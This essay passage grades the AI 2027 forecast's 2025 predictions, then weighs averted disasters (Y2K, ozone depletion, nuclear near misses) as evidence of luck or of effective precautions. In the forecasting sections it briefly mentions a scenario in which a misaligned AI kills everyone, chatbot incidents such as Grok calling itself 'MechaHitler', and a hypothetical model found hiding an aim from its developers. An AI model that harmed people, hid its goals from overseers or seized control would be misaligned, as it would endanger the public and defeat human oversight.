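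It also helps to say beforehand what would change one's mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard (2026)* grades the main predictions of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay forecasting that AI would reach human-level general ability by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Readers can use those criteria to correct the verdicts later, including the "too early" ones.

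### Grading AI 2027

The fullest example so far is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI development from 2025 to the end of 2027, when AI systems that have taken over AI research become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills everyone.

On 12 February 2026, two members of the group published their own assessment of how the predictions for 2025 had turned out. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. Some of the results were:

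| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall they put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first, although a simple average would have given a more flattering 75% and the median was 84%. At a 65% pace, the progress from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

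Even numerical predictions left room for argument. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was slightly ahead of a central forecast from the group's April 2025 model, with a score of 1.04. But the graph the group originally shared contained an error, and the score was only 0.66 when compared with the line on that graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both scores, though they could have corrected the graph and reported only the more favourable one.

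The predictions about how much AI speeds up the writing of AI software scored badly for a different reason. The AI Futures Project had come to believe that the speed-up in early 2025 was smaller than it had thought, partly because a METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Progress from that lower starting point therefore fell short of the original numbers. The group told a reader that this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. That may be true, but misjudging the present is still a mistake, and it is useful to record it.

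Separate predictions can also show which part of a forecast was wrong. A reader of the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's review of a well-known earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had been close on company spending and the price of computing power. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while Alexander put the true figure at 200%, and that difference was enough to make her whole estimate wrong. Alexander could trace the error because she had published these estimates as well as a date.

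When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, it put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, but it had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been surprisingly slow. Removing them is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now but less so for judging how well the group forecast, and some of the apparent improvement may come from the change of list. The group was open about this and about several misses. China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey showed none of the predicted growth in public attention to AI. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure of attention, which may be right but is easy to conclude after a miss.

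A change to the group's new forecasts matters more for later disputes. The group now predicts when AI will reach certain abilities if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down and the dates pass without those abilities, the group can say that its condition was not met. It will have a much better claim to this defence than someone who thinks of it afterwards, because it wrote the condition down beforehand. But it would still need to say what counts as a slowdown and how many months a slowdown excuses.

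The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions, which is some evidence that it does not share the stubbornness Tetlock found. Its forecasts moved to later dates during 2025. Then, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Pace and danger

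These grades don't measure how dangerous AI is. Ordinary training could make AI systems safe even if the scenario is right about every test score and revenue figure. The scenario could also be years too early but still right that AI systems will kill people.

One reader of the forum version complained that the claims about alignment could not be graded like those about test scores, because nobody can judge whether a model "was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. The grading came closest to testing alignment with a prediction that by late 2025 the public would no longer see incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, but users had provoked only some of Grok's. Lifland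 and Kokotajlo called the incident a "potential counterexample" and did not discuss it further.

Forecasters can make more precise predictions about alignment. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard. She gives a 70% chance that, by the end of 2028, investigators will show that some widely used model had been hiding an aim from its developers if alignment is hard, and a 20% chance if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, such a discovery should raise her probability that alignment is hard from 30% to 60%, and its absence should lower it to about 14%. If she publishes these numbers now, other people can hold her to them while it is still unknown whether alignment is hard. She should also say how thoroughly investigators have to look, because otherwise finding nothing may only mean that nobody searched.

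## What would have happened without precautions in Y2K and ozone depletion

People who warned of a disaster that never came may be right to say that it was averted because others listened to them. The preparedness paradox is that successful precautions make this hard to believe, because the people who paid for them see only the expense and that nothing happened. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) illustrates the paradox with the captain of the Titanic. People blame him for hitting the iceberg, but few would have thanked him for steering around it.

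### The paradox and its name

The phrase has had other meanings. General Omar Bradley told a congressional hearing in 1949 that military planners faced a "preparedness paradox" because the country needed an army ready to fight, but paying for one could bankrupt it. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger applied the phrase to aerospace and defence executives, who felt well prepared for geopolitical changes they could do nothing about but badly prepared for technological changes they could do much more about. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, use it to mean that organisations tend to ignore a credible warning if they can't tell when the trouble will arrive.

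Measures that stop an outbreak early also remove the evidence that anyone needed them. Calling this the "prevention paradox" became common during the covid-19 pandemic, but the term properly refers to a different point that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made in 1981. He observed that most cases of a disease can occur among people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them.

Successful precautions can make a later disaster worse. When a levee holds back a river for decades, people come to believe the land behind it is safe and build houses there. When a flood eventually comes over the top, it does more damage because of those houses.

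The name "preparedness paradox" assumes that the precautions worked, which is often what is in dispute. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, a blog post about Y2K, notes that an overblown response and a successful one look very similar afterwards, and mentions tiger repellent. Someone who sprays it every morning and never meets a tiger can cite the paradox against anyone who doubts the spray. The safe outcome can't settle whether the precautions worked, but knowing how people fared without them would help.

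### Looking at people who did nothing

The neighbour who saw one undamaged car the morning after the party could also check other guests' cars. Suppose thirty more guests drove home on worn tyres at their usual speed, and all thirty cars are undamaged too. If the road had been icy and each of these drivers had a 1 in 5 chance of crashing, the chance that all thirty got home safely would be 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. The road was almost certainly just wet. The neighbour can estimate the risk of driving without winter tyres from these thirty drivers, but couldn't have done so from the woman with winter tyres alone.

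The comparison can mislead, though. The thirty may live in the town centre, where the roads rarely freeze. The council may have gritted their route, so they benefited from a precaution they didn't take themselves. Some may have changed their tyres that afternoon without telling anybody. Several may have slid into a ditch, been pulled out, and not mentioned it. Each of these possibilities has an equivalent in the argument about Y2K.

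### The two-digit year

Until the 1990s, many programs stored years as two digits, with 1985 as 85. This saved memory, which was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, and programmers generally expected their systems to be replaced before the century ended. In 2000 the stored year would be 00, which a program could read as 1900. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would give someone born in 1965 an age of 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 and 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000.

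Programs that calculate future dates would fail before 2000. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) describes first encountering the fault in 1986, when he was in charge of communications security at a British bank. His boss pointed out that the bank's new accounting software would fail first on 180-day deposits, 180 days before the millennium, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on ordinary current accounts. The board had already approved the software and refused to change it. The boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a great deal on repairs.

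The thorough repair was to store the year as four digits, which meant changing every program and file that used the date. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the two digits and chose a pivot year. With a pivot of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This works until two systems with different pivots exchange dates. Some organisations set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

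The most frightening predictions concerned embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as lifts, electrical switchgear and medical devices. Owners often did not know where these chips were and could not reprogram them. Since banks, telephones and power stations depend on one another, people also feared that a failure in one would spread to the rest.

Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives the US Commerce Department's estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business, and research firms' estimates of $134 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates were $320 billion and $500 billion, the higher from a Newsweek journalist. Some of the money paid for new equipment that organisations would soon have bought anyway.

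### What failed

The date change caused no serious disruption anywhere, but it did not pass without faults. The Senate committee published a long list of reported failures, including these:

| Place | Reported failure |
|---|---|
| United States | The ground station of a military intelligence satellite system failed |
| United States | $50 million of Medicare payments arrived a day late |
| Delaware | 800 slot machines shut down |
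| Canada | Prison door systems failed in British Columbia |
| Egypt | Hospital dialysis machines failed |
| France | More than 15% of small businesses had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems |
| Italy | A court system in Bari erased its data for 1999 |
| Russia | A boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating |
| Ukraine | A fault at a nuclear power plant cut its output by 45% |
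| United Kingdom | About 5% of private firms had computer failures |

The committee took these reports from sources it considered reliable, but could not verify each one or be sure that Y2K was the cause. For example, boiler pumps also fail in ordinary Russian winters. The precautions themselves caused some of the listed faults. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during Y2K testing on 29 December 1999. In Milwaukee, new software that a telephone company had installed to avoid Y2K problems filled the directory's government pages with errors.

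### The sceptics' case

In 1999 the Australian economist John Quiggin mocked the Y2K scare in newspaper articles. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on preparations had been wasted. He would have repaired in advance only the "mission-critical" systems, the ones an organisation cannot do without even briefly, and handled the rest by "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break.

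His best evidence is a comparison between countries. Many observers considered Italy the least prepared of the rich countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and with months to go, the head of the body estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some countries they considered unprepared. Yet Europe was evidently running as usual by the time midnight approached New York. Small firms and schools that had ignored the problem reopened in January with few or no difficulties.

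Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available beforehand. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in that year. No critical system was known to have failed, so he thought the best estimate for 2000 was that none would, even if all repair work stopped. This argument is weaker than the comparison of countries, because large organisations had already repaired many systems by 1999 and the repairs may explain the quiet year. However, he notes that some of the organisations that came through it were poorly prepared.

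According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australian Treasury officials thought at the time that the greatest immediate threat from Y2K was a loss of business and consumer confidence. Firms knew exactly when the trouble would come and could plan how to keep working until they had fixed it.

Quiggin blames the overspending mainly on incentives. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed might save some money, but risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke. A manager who repaired everything was safe, since nobody could prove that the repairs hadn't prevented failures. Supervisors put the opposite pressure on Sam, the junior auditor. Sam's check had also given a clear answer, while the absence of Y2K failures didn't show whether the repairs had been needed.

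The public mostly lost interest in the Y2K repairs, although the preparedness paradox might lead one to expect a reaction against the people who had paid for them. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of the programme was 17 pages long and did not weigh benefits against costs.

### The defenders' case

The Senate committee judged that the effort was justified and the spending necessary, because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that the risks of inaction were too dire to do less. That is a reasonable way to defend a decision, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs. Quiggin quotes John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K work, as saying shortly after the date change that if people had stopped where they were two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end".

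Faults that programmers found in testing are better evidence. Twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin reported in *Y2K* that hardly anybody had changed their mind, and several programmers wrote in to disagree with him. One had worked on laboratory computer systems and had found faults that would have affected a company providing pathology tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory can't stop for a few days and catch up later. Another, who had worked on a Y2K project but had not found a real fault himself, suspected that without the repairs Australia's welfare systems would have crashed or left many people unpaid, probably for hours or days.

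Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, had once seen no reason to believe such stories, because countries where people did almost nothing were unaffected. In his replies to the programmers, he conceded that the repairs were a success from the viewpoint of large organisations with critical systems, but complained that the same approach had wasted other people's time and money. His example was a government body with no date-critical systems, where the advice included checking the microwave ovens.

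Surveys before the date change found that over 70% of companies had already experienced Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. This shows both that the fault was real and widespread, as the defenders say, and that companies could usually repair it after it appeared, as Quiggin argues.

### A survey from before midnight

Anderson's report on Cambridge University's computers is especially useful because it is dated 11 December 1999, before knowledge of the outcome could bias him. In July 1998 he had told the university that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours. He gave 15% to lesser but significant disruption, 60% to indirect disruption from business failures abroad, and 20% to no measurable economic damage.

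The university then inventoried its systems across more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges. Some of these treated patients or ran particle accelerators, while others worked like hotels or small offices. Most systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones only needed their date reset in January, and others would record a wrong date that nobody used. The university had to get rid of a few, including several radiation counters, two door-access systems and three intruder alarms. None of the faults would have seriously affected the university's work if ignored until the new year. Anderson observed, for example, that a locksmith can fit an ordinary lock in half an hour when an electronic door system fails.

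He concluded that the average small business owner who had done nothing was behaving rationally. In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly in case Y2K led to unrest. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he was not sure he would bother to fix it.

### How well the comparison holds up

Defenders of the precautions say that the unprepared countries had less to lose. The Senate committee pointed out that the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets and that its systems were more complex and interconnected than those of most countries. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that less advanced countries should have suffered more, because old mainframe programs were the most likely to contain the fault. His reply seems right for rich countries. But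 he divides anxious English-speaking countries too neatly from a relaxed rest of the world, since some analysts believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States.

A more serious difficulty is that precautions spread from one place to another. Anderson's university found that some of its systems, including expensive scanners, would have failed without software patches, which the manufacturers had supplied in time. A hospital in Italy with the same scanner could have received the same patch without a Y2K programme of its own. The committee also thought that multinational companies had repaired the systems in their foreign offices and pushed their host countries to prepare, and that latecomers had saved time by using American tools and experience.

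Quiggin asks why, if latecomers could rely on the work of others, Australia did not do the same. That is a good question for Australia, but comparing Italy with Australia shows only how much difference it made for one more country to prepare when manufacturers and other countries were already doing so. It doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had written the patches. Even if one country could safely skip preparing because others had done the work, it doesn't follow that their work was wasted.

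The evidence about late preparation is weaker. Koskinen told Congress that about 120 countries sent delegates to a UN meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. By June 1999, attendance had grown to more than 170 countries, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort. The committee suggested that outsiders had underestimated how much work these countries did in the last two months of the year, but admitted that reliable information was hard to get. Its members had found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and were explaining a failed forecast, much as Tetlock's experts did. Their explanations may still be true, but nobody seems to have measured how much repair work these countries did in those two months.

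Organisations also concealed failures. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had described many. The true number of faults must therefore be higher than the published one, in prepared and unprepared countries alike. But firms could hide only small failures, and no government could have concealed a week without electricity.

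### Ordinary systems and critical ones

The Y2K sceptics have the stronger argument about ordinary systems. Small firms and schools often did nothing to prepare, even though they ran much the same software as everyone else, and they had few problems they could not quickly fix. Anderson had predicted this from his inventory before the event. Most of these systems avoided serious trouble because the risk was low.

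The risk from embedded chips was also low from the start, and testing showed this before January 1, 2000. In late 1998, experts projected that 2% to 3% of the chips would fail. According to the committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested that 0.001% would. Among a million chips, that is 10 failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Owners could not have repaired most of the chips in between, so the estimate fell because people learned more about the risk.

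Fix on failure depends on other things working. A shop can get its till repaired if the telephone works, the power is on and the engineer isn't busy elsewhere. Suppose a town has 10,000 firms and enough engineers to repair 100 systems a day. If 5% of the firms have a failure, as in Britain, the repairs take five days, but if half do, they take 50. The experience of small firms in January 2000 therefore shows that they could safely neglect their own systems while banks, telephone companies and power stations looked after theirs.

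The comparison with Italy is much less helpful for critical systems, because Italy did repair them. Quiggin says that Italian efforts concentrated on critical systems, though most advocates of Y2K work thought those efforts inadequate. The comparison is therefore between a country that repaired its critical systems and countries that repaired nearly everything. It supports his policy of repairing only the critical systems. It doesn't show what would have happened in a country that left the systems in its banks, hospitals and benefit offices unrepaired, since no rich country is known to have done that.

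The remaining evidence comes from inside the organisations. Programmers remember finding faults that mattered, Anderson's old bank could not have run its accounts without a repair, and an American intelligence system failed even after years of expensive work. Effective precautions are therefore the more likely explanation for why at least some critical systems kept working. The amount of harm the repairs prevented is very uncertain. Unpaid benefits and delayed blood tests are serious, but far less so than the catastrophe Koskinen described.

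Organisations could have reduced the uncertainty by keeping an unrepaired copy of each critical system, setting its clock forward and publishing what went wrong. Many must have seen such failures in their own tests. But Anderson complained that organisations that had spent a fortune on the problem refused to share their findings.

Luck explains very little of Y2K's mild outcome. Many thousands of organisations went through the date change with different equipment and different degrees of preparation, and they could hardly all have been lucky. An AI transition might offer far fewer independent trials, which would make luck much harder to rule out.

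### The ozone layer and the world avoided

For the ozone layer, scientists have been able to simulate what would have happened without precautions. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, are so stable that they drift up to that height intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

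Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. They later strengthened the treaty until it ended almost all CFC production.

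Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated what they called the "world avoided". In their model of the atmosphere, governments never regulate ozone-destroying chemicals, and production grows by 3% a year:

| Year | In the simulated world without controls |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17% of its ozone, compared with 1980 |
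| 2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics is near zero, after a collapse that began about five years earlier |
| 2060 | Sunburning ultraviolet light in the northern mid-latitude summer has more than doubled |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67% of its ozone |

The tropical collapse shows why a model was worth having, since extending a trend line would not have predicted it. In the model, tropical ozone stays roughly constant for decades, then collapses when the air becomes cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

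The weakest part of the simulation is its account of human behaviour. It assumes that production grows 3% a year, reaching about ten times its 1987 level by 2065. Manufacturers might have changed to other chemicals without a treaty, and governments would surely have acted once people began to sunburn in half the usual time. The simulation leaves out these reactions, so the harm without the Montreal Protocol would probably have been smaller than it shows. But slower growth would have delayed the damage more than it prevented it, because the gases stay in the air for decades.

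People still cite the ozone layer as a false alarm. Marginal Revolution mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration, and in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that since nobody talks about the ozone hole any more, it was never anything to worry about. The simulation is a much better answer to them than the preparedness paradox alone. Chemists have measured the reactions in laboratories, and satellites and aircraft have measured atmospheric chlorine and ozone. Researchers can check a model by running it with actual emissions and comparing its results with measured ozone. They can then change the emissions and keep the chemistry the same.

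Y2K has no such model because there was no single process to simulate. The harm depended on millions of different programs, most of them private, and on how well people coped when one stopped. When Anderson asked experts in the electricity industry in the late 1990s where the danger lay, they disagreed. Some thought the central systems would be easy to fix and the equipment in remote substations hard, while others thought the reverse. Programmers could test individual systems by setting their clocks forward, but they couldn't test an entire economy this way.

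It is harder to estimate what would have happened without precautions for AI than for Y2K or ozone depletion. Y2K programmers knew exactly what the fault was, but AI researchers have no accepted theory that predicts what aims a system will acquire from its training, so they can't remove the precautions in a simulation and calculate what the system would have done. They would also have to predict how companies, governments and AI systems would respond to one another, which is harder than predicting whether CFC production grows by 3% a year.

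### Y2K in the argument about AI

In 2026, writers on AI use Y2K as shorthand, but some people take it to mean a false alarm and others a disaster averted. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) could be the title of an article on either side.

TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, an opinion piece by a cyber security director at the IT company CGI, treats Y2K as a case of successful prevention. It argues that organisations probably avoided much of the feared disruption by preparing. If businesses prevent the worst harms from AI, it adds, the warnings may later look hysterical, but that "will not prove they were imaginary". This is correct, though it would not prove the warnings were real either. The article gives no evidence about organisations that did not prepare, so a reader who believes Quiggin has no reason to change their mind. It also concerns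 everyday business risks, such as what data an AI system can reach and who answers for its mistakes, which are closer to the faults of January 2000 than an AI takeover would be.

People who regard Y2K as an overreaction can argue that experts exaggerated an obscure technical danger, that consultants profited from the fear, and that the AI warnings follow the same pattern. Quiggin's evidence partly supports this argument. It shows that officials and large companies can collectively greatly overestimate a risk, and that almost nobody may have a reason to point this out. But he reached his verdict by looking at countries and firms that had done little to prepare. If every leading AI company uses similar safety methods, a safe transition will leave no unprepared group for comparison. If one company neglects them and nothing goes wrong, people will have to ask whether its systems were as capable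 as the others, and whether it had adopted its rivals' precautions by using their published methods.

Y2K also had a fixed date and a fault that any programmer could understand, and a firm that guessed wrong could usually repair the damage within days. Quiggin's rule was to repair in advance whatever must not fail and leave the rest until it broke. Applied to AI, the rule would allow waiting to fix chatbots that give wrong answers, but not systems that might take control away from people, because there may be nobody able to fix that kind of failure afterwards.

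## Nuclear near misses as evidence of luck or of safety

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Historians can't compare that record with a second Cold War in which governments took fewer precautions, but they do have records of near misses. Some read these as evidence that the world was lucky, and others as evidence that the safeguards worked or that the danger was never great.

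### The Goldsboro bombs, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013), an explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

A bomb of this type could explode only after several steps, some of which normally required a person. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, examined the parts and found that the aircraft, as it broke apart, had pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb, much as a crew member would have done. The bomb's parachute opened and it landed intact, but its arming switch was still set to "safe", which kept it from exploding.

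The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started its high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts needed to set off the bomb.

Accounts of the danger differ widely. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that the US government long suggested there had been little or none. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later said that the country had escaped "by the slightest margin of chance". Eight years after the crash, Parker Jones of Sandia wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports that, by Jones's count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed.

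The first bomb's switch worked as intended, but that doesn't show it was reliable, and the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. To say how close the bomb came to exploding, we would need to know how often such a switch fails when an aircraft breaks up around it, and none of these descriptions gives a figure.

An explosion might not have started a war either, but a Sandia study had warned two years earlier that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a surprise attack.

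### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 had to surface because its batteries had run out. American ships and aircraft had been hunting it. The submarine carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

Captain Valentin Savitsky climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade. In an account published by the National Security Archive (2022), Arkhipov described aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, more than 300 cannon shells, and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below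 quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called him back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov was not on board. Three members of the B-59 crew also say that Savitsky gave the order, but none of them was on the conning tower. Arkhipov was there, but in his 1997 public account he left out his own role and mentioned nuclear weapons only in reference to a newspaper headline. He said that within a couple of minutes it became clear that the aircraft had fired past the submarine. But he also said that a captain in that position might have dived at once, believing he was at war, and a captain at war had authority to use his weapons. Arkhipov had a motive to play the incident down, because he thought the press was trying to defame the Soviet navy's commanders.

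The story became famous in 2002, when the archive's director told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a news report from that week, stated that an attack would almost certainly have led to annihilating retaliation. But the order to fire would have led to general nuclear war only if the torpedo officer obeyed, the torpedo hit a ship, the United States replied with nuclear weapons, and the exchange spread beyond the sea. Nobody knows how likely these steps were. If each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of general nuclear war after the order would have been 41%. At 50% per step, it would have been 6%.

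### The NORAD false alarm, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the joint American and Canadian air defence command), the US bomber command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war also took off, without him.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

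The alarm ended because NORAD's other ways of detecting missiles showed nothing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the staff were sceptical from the beginning, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time.

The best-known detail comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary. He wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and did not witness it. The date is also uncertain. The archive placed the call in November 1979, and Gates blamed the false alarm on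 exercise tapes, which fits that incident. Others place it on 3 June 1980, when a different false alarm began at 2.26 in the morning.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that more false alarms were likely, but that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because people checked the data. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, disagreed, arguing that the same error could have been far more dangerous if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at that moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis.

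An opinion piece in Warrior Maven takes Brown's side. According to the piece, *Report on Recent False Alerts* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), from the Senate's inquiry into the false alarms, found that the military had never convened a Missile Attack Conference. That is good evidence that the alarms before 1980 did not escalate far, but it doesn't show how far one would have escalated in a crisis like that of October 1962.

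### Petrov's alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite had detected sunlight. Its infrared sensor looked for the heat of rocket exhaust. Close to the equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana were in line, and high clouds above the base could have reflected the light. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars had detected nothing. The radars can't have helped him much,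 because they gave only about 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites. Petrov decided in under five minutes, when the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack.

Whether his decision prevented a war depends on what would have happened if he had confirmed the alarm. Pavel Podvig, writing for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), argues there would have been no launch. Three higher command centres had to assess the warning. More importantly, the Soviet plan was to wait until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before firing back. At most, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders who had been told of an attack and had just a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

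Podvig specialises in Soviet plans, and his argument about them is strong. But he goes too far when he calls it "certain" that somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, since he also writes that we don't know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. In 2000, he and his co-authors had called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear who could have ordered a launch.

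PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) is harsher, saying that the satellite system was still on trial and had no role in launch decisions, and that Petrov kept changing his story, for example about whether the bunker had a red button. Much of this rests on letters from one retired general. The claim about the satellites also conflicts with Forden and colleagues, who say that the Soviet Union had brought them into its command system in the year of the alarm. Petrov's inconsistencies are a reason to doubt his details, but they have no bearing on how the generals above him would have treated a confirmed alarm. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that the alert had already reached the General Staff automatically.

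### What was luck and what was design

In each case, something that people had arranged in advance helped to prevent disaster, and so did something that nobody had arranged:

| Incident | By design | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro | The first bomb's switch stayed at "safe" | The impact that turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" also broke its contacts |
| B-59 | The captain's order had to go through a torpedo officer | The stairway was blocked, and Arkhipov was on this submarine rather than one of the other three |
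| NORAD | Separate sensors could contradict the display | There was no crisis that day |
| Petrov | Higher command centres also had to assess the alarm | The reflections looked like five missiles and not several hundred |

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, attributes the avoidance of nuclear war mostly to design and good judgement. He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had almost always been prudent. He rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". John Mueller, who is similarly sceptical of AI warnings, goes further. He has argued since the 1980s that the great powers had no wish to repeat the Second World War and would have avoided another one even without nuclear weapons. If so, leaders who received an ambiguous warning would have looked for reasons to disbelieve it. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*,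 also thinks people exaggerate the danger, but he makes an exception for the Cuban missile crisis.

Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* uses declassified documents and interviews to study cases in which countries nearly used nuclear weapons, and concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote it, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that denying this is dangerous because it makes leaders too confident that they can control a nuclear crisis. Sagan similarly argues that officials who blame each false alarm on a cheap computer chip or a careless technician can go on believing that the system as a whole is foolproof.

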